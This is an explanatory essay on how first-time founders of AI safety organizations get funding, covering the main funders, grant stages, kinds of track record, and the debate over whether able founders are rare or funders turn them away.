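# Funders' willingness to back first-time founders of AI safety organizations

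## How a new AI safety organization gets its first money

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially a global catastrophe. Some of this work happens inside AI companies, universities and government institutes. Independent organizations, most of them small and young, do the rest. They test AI models for dangerous abilities, study how the models work inside, train researchers or draft policy. Their founders had often never run an organization before, and the organizations' first money usually came as a grant from a philanthropic funder.

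Funders say they want more founders of AI safety organizations. Luke Muehlhauser leads the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), he wrote that no significant project is working on perhaps most of the activities that would make advanced AI go better, mainly because funders receive no promising applications for them. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, puts part of the blame on funders. He argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that grantmakers, who investigate proposals and recommend grants, have held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes on purpose.

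### Why grants and not sales

An organization that tries to prevent a catastrophe can't rely on revenue to fund its next hire or show whether its work is useful, as a firm that sells accounting software can. Its success means that a catastrophe doesn't happen, which benefits everybody, so no particular customer has much reason to pay for it. Muehlhauser's list of gaps includes a better system for reporting AI incidents, channels for rival countries to calm a crisis, and technology for checking compliance with AI treaties, none of which has an obvious buyer. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders adds that even a safety company with sales can't use them to guide its work, since revenue will not necessarily track the impact that matters.

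Some AI safety work can be sold to customers. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in young companies. It has invested in Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where in the world an AI model is running, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. Both have customers who stand to lose something themselves. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argued that safety will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone. He also conceded, against his interest as an investor, that profit-seeking alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems.

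### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is much larger than the other funders. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research, but since September 2026 its Project Tailwind, an open call for founders, has offered first grants of $200,000 to $2 million.

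The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders advise on how to give away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, puts SFF's main 2026 round at $63 million across 115 grants, an average of about $550,000. The 2025 total was $34 million across 88 grants. A newcomer's first money from SFF is normally a Speculation Grant, made by one of about 40 trusted individuals, who each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

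People seeking very small first grants long turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Its recorded giving dropped from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million by 2025, and in August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and closing the fund. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which began with only about $1 million, has taken over this role and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

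On Manifund, anyone can post a public proposal and any donor can fund it. Donors gave about $7 million to about 167 projects there in the first ten months of 2026, in amounts of up to $500,000. Manifund also gives budgets to regrantors, people who make grants on their own judgement; 13 of them gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, has become the largest source of tiny grants by number, with nearly 1,200 "rapid grants" that average about $3,000.

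Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and aimed to move $200 million in 2026. It finds its grantees itself and has no open call, so a newcomer needs an introduction. Some funders invest as well as give grants. Halcyon Futures, for example, offers nonprofits seed grants of up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies.

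Only a small part of the money is therefore open to general applications. The thirteen funders in Manifund's overview expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026. The six that Manifund marks as open to general applications account for about $142 million, or 8 percent. These figures are partly guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient Giving does take applications under particular calls. Even so, a founder unknown to grantmakers is competing mainly for the smaller pools of money.

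### From a first grant to a renewal

Suppose a software engineer at a cloud-computing company wants to build tools that detect dangerous AI behaviour in the real world, another gap on Muehlhauser's list. She has enough savings for a few months, a short plan and no organization.

A first-time founder needs time first. BlueDot's rapid grants provide up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. If she wants to leave her job, BlueDot also offers career transition grants of up to $200,000. These grants are small compared with Coefficient Giving's, but when EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and that many people never try because they must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job.

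If the pilot goes well, she looks for a pre-seed grant to develop the idea and find a team. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months, though it calls these Seed Grants. Coefficient Giving offers pre-seed funding for 9 to 18 months and does not require a legal entity. It recommends that founders spend some of that time talking to people already working on the problem. She may find that her plan would work better as a new team inside an existing organization, and Coefficient Giving will consider that pitch too.

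A founder eventually needs a legal home for her project. This can be her own charity or company, or a fiscal sponsor, which is an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) will not fund her without one. Once she is awarded a Speculation Grant, the money usually arrives within a month, while a full SFF round takes six to eight months. SFF also reports that over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Applications normally need a Speculation Grant to be evaluated, so this figure doesn't show how many applicants fail to get one.

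The next step is a seed grant, which a founding team uses to hire staff and launch. Coefficient Giving's seed grants range from $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. Promising candidates write a proposal describing their track record, abilities and plan, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer every submission.

Finally, a grantee whose work is going well can ask for a renewal before the first grant runs out, and the renewal can be much larger. The research group Epoch AI, for example, received a recommendation for $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four. Good work does not guarantee more money, however. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explained that a group the funder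 rates well may still lack money because it is in the queue for investigation, or because the extra spending would do some good but fall short of the expected value per dollar that a proposal must reach.

At least two AI safety organizations grew out of small grants from regrantors on Manifund. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which in 2026 received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. In October 2023, another regrantor gave $7,200 to fund five weeks of Rob Long's research on whether AI systems might be conscious. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose both examples to advertise its programme, so they show that this route can work but not how many people who start on it fail to get further.

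### Three kinds of track record

A "track record" means past results that a funder can check, but the phrase can refer to different kinds of results. A founding record means having started an organization and kept it going. A research record consists of papers, tools or discoveries that other experts can judge. A management record means having hired people, run a team and kept to a budget, perhaps in an organization that somebody else built. Each kind of record addresses a different concern about a founder. Good papers, for example, are evidence that a founder will choose worthwhile problems, but they don't show whether the founder can dismiss a bad hire.

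First-time founders have not started an organization before, but they may have a strong record in research, policy or management that a funder can check. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The announcement introduced Tsimerman as a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and mentioned no earlier organization. If a first-time founder is an engineer who has run a department of sixty people, a grantmaker can telephone her old colleagues. An unproven founder is a first-time founder who also lacks a strong record of this kind, for example a 23-year-old engineer who has only written some clever blog posts.

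Much of the disagreement about funders comes from people having different first-time founders in mind. The grant to Tsimerman shows that funders will back someone who has never founded anything, but not whether they would back the 23-year-old. Coefficient Giving's guidance for founders says it would be interested in any one of several qualifications, including experience founding or scaling an organization, strong technical ability, deep research expertise and skill at spotting talent. Of these, research expertise seems to have helped founders most often. Kidd observed that many successful founders in the field work in research-heavy roles, including Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn, and attributed this to a culture that rewards technical prestige over building things. People who understand the research may also make better founders of research organizations, and we can't tell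 from these examples which explanation is right.

### Whether few organizations form

No official register of AI safety organizations exists, but a public list from September 2025 includes 70 technical organizations and 45 that do policy, advocacy or other non-technical work. Together they had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, compared with about 400 in 2022. The number of technical organizations grew by about 24 percent a year between 2010 and 2025. Excluding one duplicate, 9 of the technical organizations were founded in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 5 in the first nine months of 2025. Without university groups and government bodies, the count falls to 8 for 2022 and 13 for 2024. Of the non-technical organizations, including government offices, 4 were founded in 2022, 7 in 2023 and 11 in 2024.

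In a reply to a critic, Kidd estimated that about 150 organizations promote AI safety. Kidd gave the figure in passing, without a list to support it, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

Manifund's grant database, *Trace*, does not record when recipients were founded, so it cannot provide a better count on its own. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database held over 4,500 grants to more than 1,800 recipients at its launch in August 2026. Those recipients include animal welfare groups because the source data included their grants. AI assigned most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and some may be wrong.

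More AI safety organizations are forming than a few years ago, and applications have improved as well. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications as an SFF recommender in 2021, then finding an abundance in 2024 and still more in 2025. New organizations are few only relative to the work that nobody is doing and the money on offer. At 24 percent a year, the number of organizations grows by about half in two years, whereas Coefficient Giving's commitments to the field were on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Existing organizations can use some of that money to expand, as Epoch AI is doing, but they will not fill every gap on Muehlhauser's list.

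The counts are incomplete. Readers of the September 2025 list pointed out that it omits many Chinese groups and perhaps dozens of others. It also records only a handful of closures, probably because organizations that started and quickly failed were never added. No count includes the people who matter most to the dispute, those who wanted to start an organization but could not get the money. One small funding round offers limited evidence about them. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications in 2026 for $1 million in funding. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and 33 received money. Not all of the applicants were trying to found an organization, and an endorsement doesn't prove that a project was good, but the reviewers clearly liked more projects than the money could cover.

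There are four possible explanations. Able founders may be rare, because few people combine good judgement about AI with the skill and the wish to run an organization. Funders may turn able founders away because they want a track record they can check and dislike bets that will probably fail. Funders may employ too few grantmakers to judge people they don't already know. Or funders may be right to be careful, because a bad safety organization can do harm as well as waste money.

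## The view that able founders are rare

Some funders believe they could pay for many more AI safety organizations if more people were able to start good ones. When Coefficient Giving introduced Project Tailwind, it wrote that top talent is the bottleneck to progress. It has set up a talent scouts programme and offered a bounty for successful referrals, which suggests that it holds this belief sincerely and isn't just using it as an excuse to turn people away.

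"Able founders are rare" can mean that few people have the abilities, or that many have them but prefer other work. The difference matters because funders can use money to attract someone from a good job, but they can't use it to quickly turn a brilliant theorist into someone who can run a team of thirty.

### What the work demands

Coefficient Giving gives would-be founders a daunting account of the job. They need a theory of change, a step-by-step explanation of how their work would reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, someone who wants to build technology to check compliance with AI treaties has to explain which countries might sign such a treaty, why they would let inspectors near their computers, and why the technology has to exist before negotiations start. Founders can't test most of these steps before spending the money. They may then work for years towards an outcome that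 is nearly impossible to measure, without sales figures to show when they are on the wrong track.

Asking experts only partly helps, because they disagree about fundamentals. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) polled 59 attendees of a summit on existential risks that February. Their estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent. They also disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is a real strategy or merely a hope. A founder has to choose a side in these disputes, because the choice determines which projects are worth starting.

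As in any start-up, founders also have to hire, raise money, manage people, explain the work and deal with outsiders who have a stake in it. Coefficient Giving wants people who move quickly and can build excellent teams, but who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. That last condition rules out many of the people who are best at these tasks.

The combination of traits a founder needs can be rare even if each trait is fairly common. Suppose, purely for illustration, that among 1,000 people who know the field well, one in five has the judgement to pick a worthwhile project, one in five could run an organization, and one in four would be willing to. If these traits are independent, 10 people have all three (1,000 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/4). If only one in ten of the people with good judgement could run an organization, the number falls to 5, and if two in five could, it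 rises to 20.

Allowing for co-founders greatly increases the number of possible organizations. In the same example, 50 willing people have the judgement and 50 can run an organization, with 10 people in both groups. Those 10 could each start an organization alone, and the other 80 could form 40 pairs, making 50 organizations instead of 10. If only 5 people had both talents, the total would still be 50, because the other 90 could form 45 pairs. This assumes that everyone finds a suitable partner and that a pair works as well as one person with both talents, which is optimistic. Still, it suggests that some of the apparent shortage of founders may exist because potential co-founders have not been introduced to each other.

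Resolution, the research group that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, was looking for the second member of such a pair in 2026. It already had the money and nearly 30 staff when it advertised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* for an operational co-founder to work beside its leader, Geoffrey Irving. One suitable background it mentioned was growing a research nonprofit from 20 people to 200. The 115 organizations on the public list from September 2025 averaged fewer than ten full-time staff, so few people can have gained that experience inside the field. Money was plainly not the obstacle, though the advertisement doesn't show that good candidates failed to appear.

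### Temperament and status

The arithmetic doesn't show whether concern about AI and the ability to run things tend to go together. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that they tend not to. He wrote that the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI are sceptical, averse to risk and drawn to theory, and that a different sort of person charms investors, starts companies and releases a rough early product to see what happens. If Kidd is right, a field that recruits people by explaining how AI could end in disaster will attract few natural founders.

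Kidd traced the pattern to the field's origins. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and rationalism, a movement devoted to clearer thinking, did much to popularize AI safety. Their early leaders were mostly academics and technology workers who did not manage teams. According to Kidd, rationalists admire "wizard power", such as making an original research contribution, more than "king power", such as raising money and leading a large group of researchers.

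Newcomers notice which roles the field admires. Kidd pointed out that the AI safety founders interviewed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, are almost always in research-heavy roles, and he thought the organization's career guide to founding looked unfinished. Researchers also often get better pay and better access to offices and advisers. An ambitious 25-year-old who could do either job therefore has good reasons to choose research, even if the field needs her more as a founder.

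Kidd cited growth rates from MATS as evidence that the field lacks founders. Applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50 percent a year and applications from trainees faster still, while the number of working researchers grew by only 25 percent. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but growth of 25 percent a year would make it only about six times larger. Even a tenfold increase would require about 33 percent a year. Kidd concluded that founders and training programmes were the main constraints. The figures show that people want to enter the field faster than it absorbs them, but a lack of money for new posts would produce the same gap.

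The claim about temperament is plausible, but Kidd had no measurements to support it. He described the essay as a lot of hot takes with less backing than he would like, and disclosed a conflict of interest because he helps run the kind of organization he wants people to admire more. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a counterexample in reply, asking whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd had smaller safety organizations in mind, but some people who worried about AI have clearly been able to win over investors.

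The status of founding, at least, can change. By the summer of 2026, MATS was advertising a "Founding & Field-Building" track alongside its research tracks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 448*. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals, for 12 weeks. If many would-be founders chose research because nobody offered them anything else, programmes like this should attract some of them within a few years.

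### The pull of AI companies

Kidd compared jobs within AI safety, but for many able people the tempting alternative is a job at a company that builds AI, where the pay is hard for a charity to match. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that figure for a workforce of about 4,000. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its roughly 5,300 staff in a single quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 each, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. That quarterly average overstates what a typical employee earns, since it includes payroll taxes and benefits and a few people hold far more stock than the rest. It is still well above the $200,000 maximum of BlueDot's career transition grants.

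The quarterly figure also omits the cost of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive if they stay long enough and the company completes its stock-market listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) put the future expense for these units at $23.7 billion. That would be more than $4 million per employee if spread evenly. Most of the awards take four years to earn in full.

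Employees also hold options to buy shares cheaply. These were worth $98 billion on paper in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), though about $48 billion of that could not yet be exercised. Employees who resign to start a nonprofit normally give up any options they have not yet earned. Coefficient Giving lets founders pay themselves competitive salaries and says it can usually solve problems with pay, but a nonprofit has no shares to offer.

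The companies also hire far more people than the independent organizations do. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. In those 21 months it added about four times as many people as all the organizations on the September 2025 list employed. One respondent to the summit survey complained that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for these companies.

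These figures suggest that there are more than a few able people, but that they prefer other work. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially at the leading AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own projects. Stock gives employees a reason to stay until they have earned it, but after that it can make leaving easier. In April 2026 Anthropic bought back about $4.7 billion of shares from holders who included current and former employees. An engineer who has sold a few million dollars' worth can live without a salary for years and pay for a pilot herself.

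### What funders say they find

Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave some of the most specific testimony on the funders' side before the name change. A critic had written that Open Philanthropy gave technical AI safety surprisingly little support and had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for it. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving for a year or two, and said the shortage was partly due to trouble hiring people with the technical knowledge. But he said that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found. He expected to publish an open call for applications within months, which suggests he was writing shortly before Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025).

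The comment is better evidence than a complaint about poor applications, because the team had gone looking for opportunities, but it is weaker evidence about founders than about projects. A shovel-ready project already has a plan and people who can start work. A search for excellent projects of that kind would miss able people with half-formed ideas and full-time jobs, even if there were hundreds of them. Favaloro also did not describe how the team searched or whom it asked, and a team short of grantmakers can't have looked everywhere.

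By May 2026, Coefficient Giving had shifted its emphasis towards creating projects. One of its grantmakers wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of new projects needed to be started, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. Where good applications were still missing, staff chose which gaps to fill and headhunted founders for them. The grantmaker reported "strong success" with this approach, though it took far more staff time per dollar granted.

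That success makes the founder shortage look less severe. If headhunters can find a strong founder for a project that attracted no good application, that founder existed but had not applied. But the grantmaker did not say how many founders were hired or rejected, and headhunters start with people whose abilities others can vouch for, so their success is little evidence of how many unproven founders could do the job.

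The summit survey is often cited for the broader claim that the field lacks talent. It reports wide agreement in attendees' memos that talent, not funding, is now the binding constraint on AI safety. No survey question measured this agreement, and "talent" covers researchers and managers as well as founders. One commenter objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, which in his view represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The attendees know the field well, but many have probably heard the same claim from one another.

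Zvi Mowshowitz saw more worthy applications at SFF in 2025 than in 2021, which is evidence against the view that able founders are rare. He also noted that many of the strong applicants in 2025 were growing beyond what the recommenders could support, so part of the increase came from organizations that already existed. Even so, the supply of good proposals grew within a few years, as the field did.

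### What applications can't reveal

A funder sees only the people who apply. It receives 10 good applications whether 10 able founders exist and all apply, or 100 exist and only 10 apply. In either case, its grantmakers could honestly report that good founders are hard to find. To learn which is the case, the funder has to change how it seeks applicants, for example by approaching people who never applied or by making it known that newcomers stand a chance.

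A funder's reputation for refusing newcomers would make good applicants look scarce by discouraging them from applying. It may put off the best candidates first, because an engineer with a well-paid job loses more by spending months on a doubtful proposal than someone with nothing else to do, and so needs a better chance of success. The funder would then receive weak proposals and reject most of them, which would strengthen its reputation for refusing newcomers.

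Hiring provides some evidence of this process. Commenting on the appeal for more grantmakers, a person who has advised SFF complained that organizations announce a desperate need for people, attract thousands of clever applicants and then reject them all. He had therefore mostly stopped urging suitable friends to answer such appeals. He was talking about jobs at funders, not grants for founders, and one person's habits are weak evidence. But would-be founders hear similar stories from their friends and have as much reason to be discouraged.

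A defender of the scarcity view can reply that real founders persist, and that someone who gives up because of an unpromising form might also give up when her first employee quits. Kidd considered a version of this argument and answered it partly from his own history. He thought that without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22, he would have struggled to make the connections and good impressions that helped MATS grow. MATS now trains researchers on a large scale, so judging founders only by persistence could have deprived the field of one of its main sources of staff. Persistence surely matters, but a founder also has to meet the right people, which is partly luck.

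A funder's standards also affect how many able founders it finds. If its grantmakers look for a record they can check, they will not rate an able founder without one as a good applicant. Coefficient Giving has said that it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to prioritize its most important bets. When such a funder reports a shortage of founders, it may mean that it lacks outstanding founders for the projects it most wants, while merely good founders go without money.

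Funders also have an interest in the scarcity explanation, because if able founders hardly exist, nobody can blame funders for the gaps in the field. That is no reason to dismiss their testimony, and they have also made less comfortable admissions. Favaloro conceded the shortage of grantmakers in the same comment, and in September 2026 Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its work. But job advertisements work better if readers believe that people like them are rare, and Coefficient Giving's claim that talent is the bottleneck appears in an advertisement for founders, while its account of the grantmaker shortage appears in one for grantmakers.

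### What should happen if money becomes plentiful

A very large amount of new money may be on the way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Investors have since discussed a valuation about four times as high. Much of the money may go to other causes, and nobody knows when it will arrive, but even a modest share would be large for AI safety.

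If few people are able to found a good organization, more funding should barely increase the number of good new ones. The extra money would go to existing organizations, which would bid up the salaries of the same few people, or to weaker proposals, or it would sit unspent. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicted something close to this for AI policy in Washington, where only a handful of advocacy organizations could use large donations. Newly rich donors would either give those organizations more than they could handle or hold their money back. But Leicht thought there was still time to build alternatives, and noted that the existing groups have a strong incentive to protect their position. New organizations might therefore fail to appear for reasons other than a shortage of able founders.

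If able people exist but prefer other work, generous and secure funding should persuade some of them to found organizations. The first would probably be experienced staff at AI companies, who know the problems and may already have money of their own. Unproven founders would mainly increase the number of applications, which alone would show little because easily available funding also attracts weak proposals. More useful evidence would be the number of new organizations that do good work a few years later. If many more of these were founded soon after funding became easier to get, that would be strong evidence against the claim that few people have the ability, because hardly anyone learns to run an organization in a few months.

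## The view that funders turn away able founders

A funder may refuse an able founder because it considers her too risky, or because nobody on its staff has time to find out how good she is. She often can't tell which, since many refusals come without reasons. Hiring more grantmakers would address the second problem but not the first, because a funder that is too cautious would go on refusing newcomers until it changed what it accepts. If a funder that is short of grantmakers simply became bolder, it would pay for projects that nobody had examined.

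*EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), an essay about effective altruism funders in general, called these explanations "high standards" and "vetting bottleneck". Its author suspected that both applied, and published anonymously to avoid harming projects that might need those funders' money. One reader replied that the two are hard to separate completely, because a funder with no standards wouldn't need grantmakers, and one with high enough standards wouldn't find enough projects however many grantmakers it had.

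### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued that existing organizations were growing too slowly to employ all the capable people available. He called his post "certainly biased" because he had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure counts people who could do useful work within a month of starting a job, and the upper one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based the guess informally on Apollo's own hiring round, the quality of people whom training programmes and established labs had rejected, and conversations with other employers.

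Existing organizations could have hired these people eventually, but he thought that would take too long. Making advanced AI safe might need as many people as the Manhattan Project (130,000) or the Apollo space programme (400,000), and he estimated that the field had 100 to 500. A handful of existing organizations might grow tenfold every four years. He wanted tenfold growth every two years because he expected transformative AI by about 2033 or earlier. He thought this pace would probably require new organizations.

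He also thought the field would lose little if idle people started an organization and it collapsed, because most of them would otherwise have done no safety work, and they could take what they had learned to another employer. He therefore favoured paying a fairly junior group to try for a year if it had a somewhat reasonable plan. His proposed "starter package" would provide up to five people with $100,000 to $300,000 each, including salaries, computing and office costs.

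Hobbhahn's argument is weakened because nearly all of his evidence concerns employees. Someone Apollo would gladly hire may not know how to run a team or raise money. Hobbhahn himself listed a lack of people with both entrepreneurial and technical skill among the possible causes of the shortage, and he described many people as "lurking", ready to join a new organization if somebody else took charge. That fits the view that founders are rare. He replied that people can learn to lead research. He knew many without that experience whom he would trust with a team of three to ten, and he expected them to make mistakes at first and improve.

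Hobbhahn named two junior researchers he would have given $500,000 or more for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, which Manifund's regrantors had just helped to start. The other led research at Cadenza Labs, whose team wrote under the post that it was still looking for money. One good pick is only slight evidence, but Hobbhahn made it in advance, whereas funders usually choose their success stories afterwards.

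Readers disputed parts of the argument. One asked why organizations advertised such high salaries if so many good candidates were available. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that the fund lacked money and strategic vision more than time to judge applications. The manager expected the fund to put independent researchers and existing grantees ahead of most new organizations even if its income doubled. This preference may reflect caution, or only that a fund making mostly small grants was badly placed to launch an organization.

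Hobbhahn's post is better evidence about 2023 than about the present. He wrote it less than a year after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the field. The field's staff grew by roughly 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, which is fast but far below the pace he wanted. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot now offer pre-seed grants similar to his starter package, and some funders approved grants much faster in 2026.

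### A higher bar for founders

The most informative reply to Hobbhahn's post came from Ajeya Cotra, who then ran technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She was the only person there who focused mainly on funding technical research, and she had no team. She had started in November 2022 and spent several months on applicants whom the FTX collapse had left without money. Since then, renewals and referrals from existing advisers had taken up much of her time. She had chosen not to launch an open call for applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

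Cotra also said that Open Philanthropy had "a different and higher bar" for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain or do a PhD. In its experience, seed funding often led to complications that other grants did not, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. Open Philanthropy was overworked, but more staff would not automatically change this policy.

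The shortage of staff time and the lack of a settled policy made each other worse. Senior staff hadn't had time to work out what they thought about funding new research organizations, so a grantmaker had to think through every such proposal from scratch. That took longer and made her more reluctant to begin. Cotra said she could imagine reaching a different view after more thought. Some of what looked like caution to applicants therefore came from senior staff not having had time to settle their views.

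### The charge of throttling

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd accused grantmakers of restricting the growth of organizations that already have some money. He wrote that a general feeling that fast growth is risky had also made founding an organization seem out of step with the field's culture. When a grantmaker holds back a promising group, other would-be founders learn that funders may not support ambitious plans, and fewer of them try. Kidd cited an influential 2022 memo that opposed building a mass movement around AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. The leading AI companies went on to grow two- to threefold a year, apparently without being troubled by dilution.

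Kidd did not name an organization that a funder had held back, and he conceded that holding a group back can be right in particular cases. The history of MATS, which he helps run, is also some evidence against the charge. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students, according to Coefficient Giving's chief executive, quoted in Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and cohorts now have around 100. But a funder can support one group early and still hold others back. Kidd and Hobbhahn both stand to gain if funders become more generous to founders, though running an organization has given them direct experience of how funders behave.

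Coefficient Giving's attitude to growth had changed by 2026, at least towards groups it already funded. Hazell, who had just left after two and a half years as a grantmaker there, described pushing applicants to be more ambitious as an ordinary part of the job. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser said his team paid special attention to helping its best-performing grantees expand. That does little for founders who have yet to receive a first grant.

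### How caution keeps newcomers out

The most familiar complaint is that a founder needs a track record to get money and money to build a track record. For example, an engineer who wants to build tools that detect dangerous AI behaviour may have nothing to show a funder because she has a full-time job, which she can't leave without a grant. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund, favours people who have already done valuable work, especially in a related area, according to its *Our grantmaking process*. Its managers are also open to people new to AI safety who show other signs of promise. This exception helps a first-time founder with a management record more than an unproven one.

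In 2021, a would-be organizer of effective altruism groups told managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund that funders had shown no interest until the organizer could demonstrate success. The organizer thought the funders were right, but objected to how this divided the risk. If the project failed, the organizer would bear the whole cost, and if it succeeded, the best reward would be future funding and perhaps some back pay. By contrast, an entrepreneur who succeeds without investors keeps a larger share of the company. Several managers said they were open to paying for past expenses, but such payments help only people who could afford the expenses up front.

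If founders have to prove themselves at their own expense, funders select for savings as well as ability. Hobbhahn observed that almost nobody with a family or an established career would risk working alone on uncertain money. Small first grants are the obvious remedy. A commenter on *EA is risk-constrained* (2020) favoured a bolder experiment, in which a funder would give about ten people money to work on whatever they thought most valuable and see what happened.

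References can substitute for a track record, but only if the grantmaker knows the referee. In a field this small, useful referees tend to work in the same few offices and attend the same events as the grantmakers. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, commenting on Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), said one reason for not returning was that they had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision.

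Favouritism need not be the cause, because a grantmaker's friend may submit a better proposal than an equally able stranger. People who talk to grantmakers socially find out what they want and can reshape a plan before submitting it. Other applicants may not learn this even from a rejection. When the 2019 essay's author later applied to another fund, the rejection amounted to "no", with nothing about what the managers would have preferred.

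Funders also defer to one another. The fund manager who replied to Hobbhahn suspected that most other funders lacked either the technical knowledge or the nerve to back projects that Open Philanthropy had passed over. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes a start-up that approached at least four grantmaking organizations. Three deferred to a fourth, so applying to all four gave the start-up only one real chance of funding. The fourth promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not given one when the essay appeared.

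Founders who do get money often get too little to hire anyone. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $38,000 between May 2023 and March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). That can support one person for some months, but not a job offer to an experienced engineer, who would want at least a year's security before leaving a software company. A researcher who commented on Hobbhahn's post had several friends with PhDs who disliked their software jobs and wanted to join an interpretability lab for a year or longer, if there were money for it. A founder who works alone may produce good research, but she will still have no record of managing people when she asks for a larger grant.

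Grantmakers also have more reason to fear a bad grant than a missed opportunity. If a new organization collapses, everyone can see who funded it. Hobbhahn suggested that funders had become more conservative because of disappointments such as Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which became one of the largest developers of the technology that worries AI safety funders. But if a funder rejects someone who would have built an excellent organization, the organization never exists and nobody sees the mistake. Venture capitalists sometimes find out about such mistakes, because a company they turned down may become famous and make their rivals rich.

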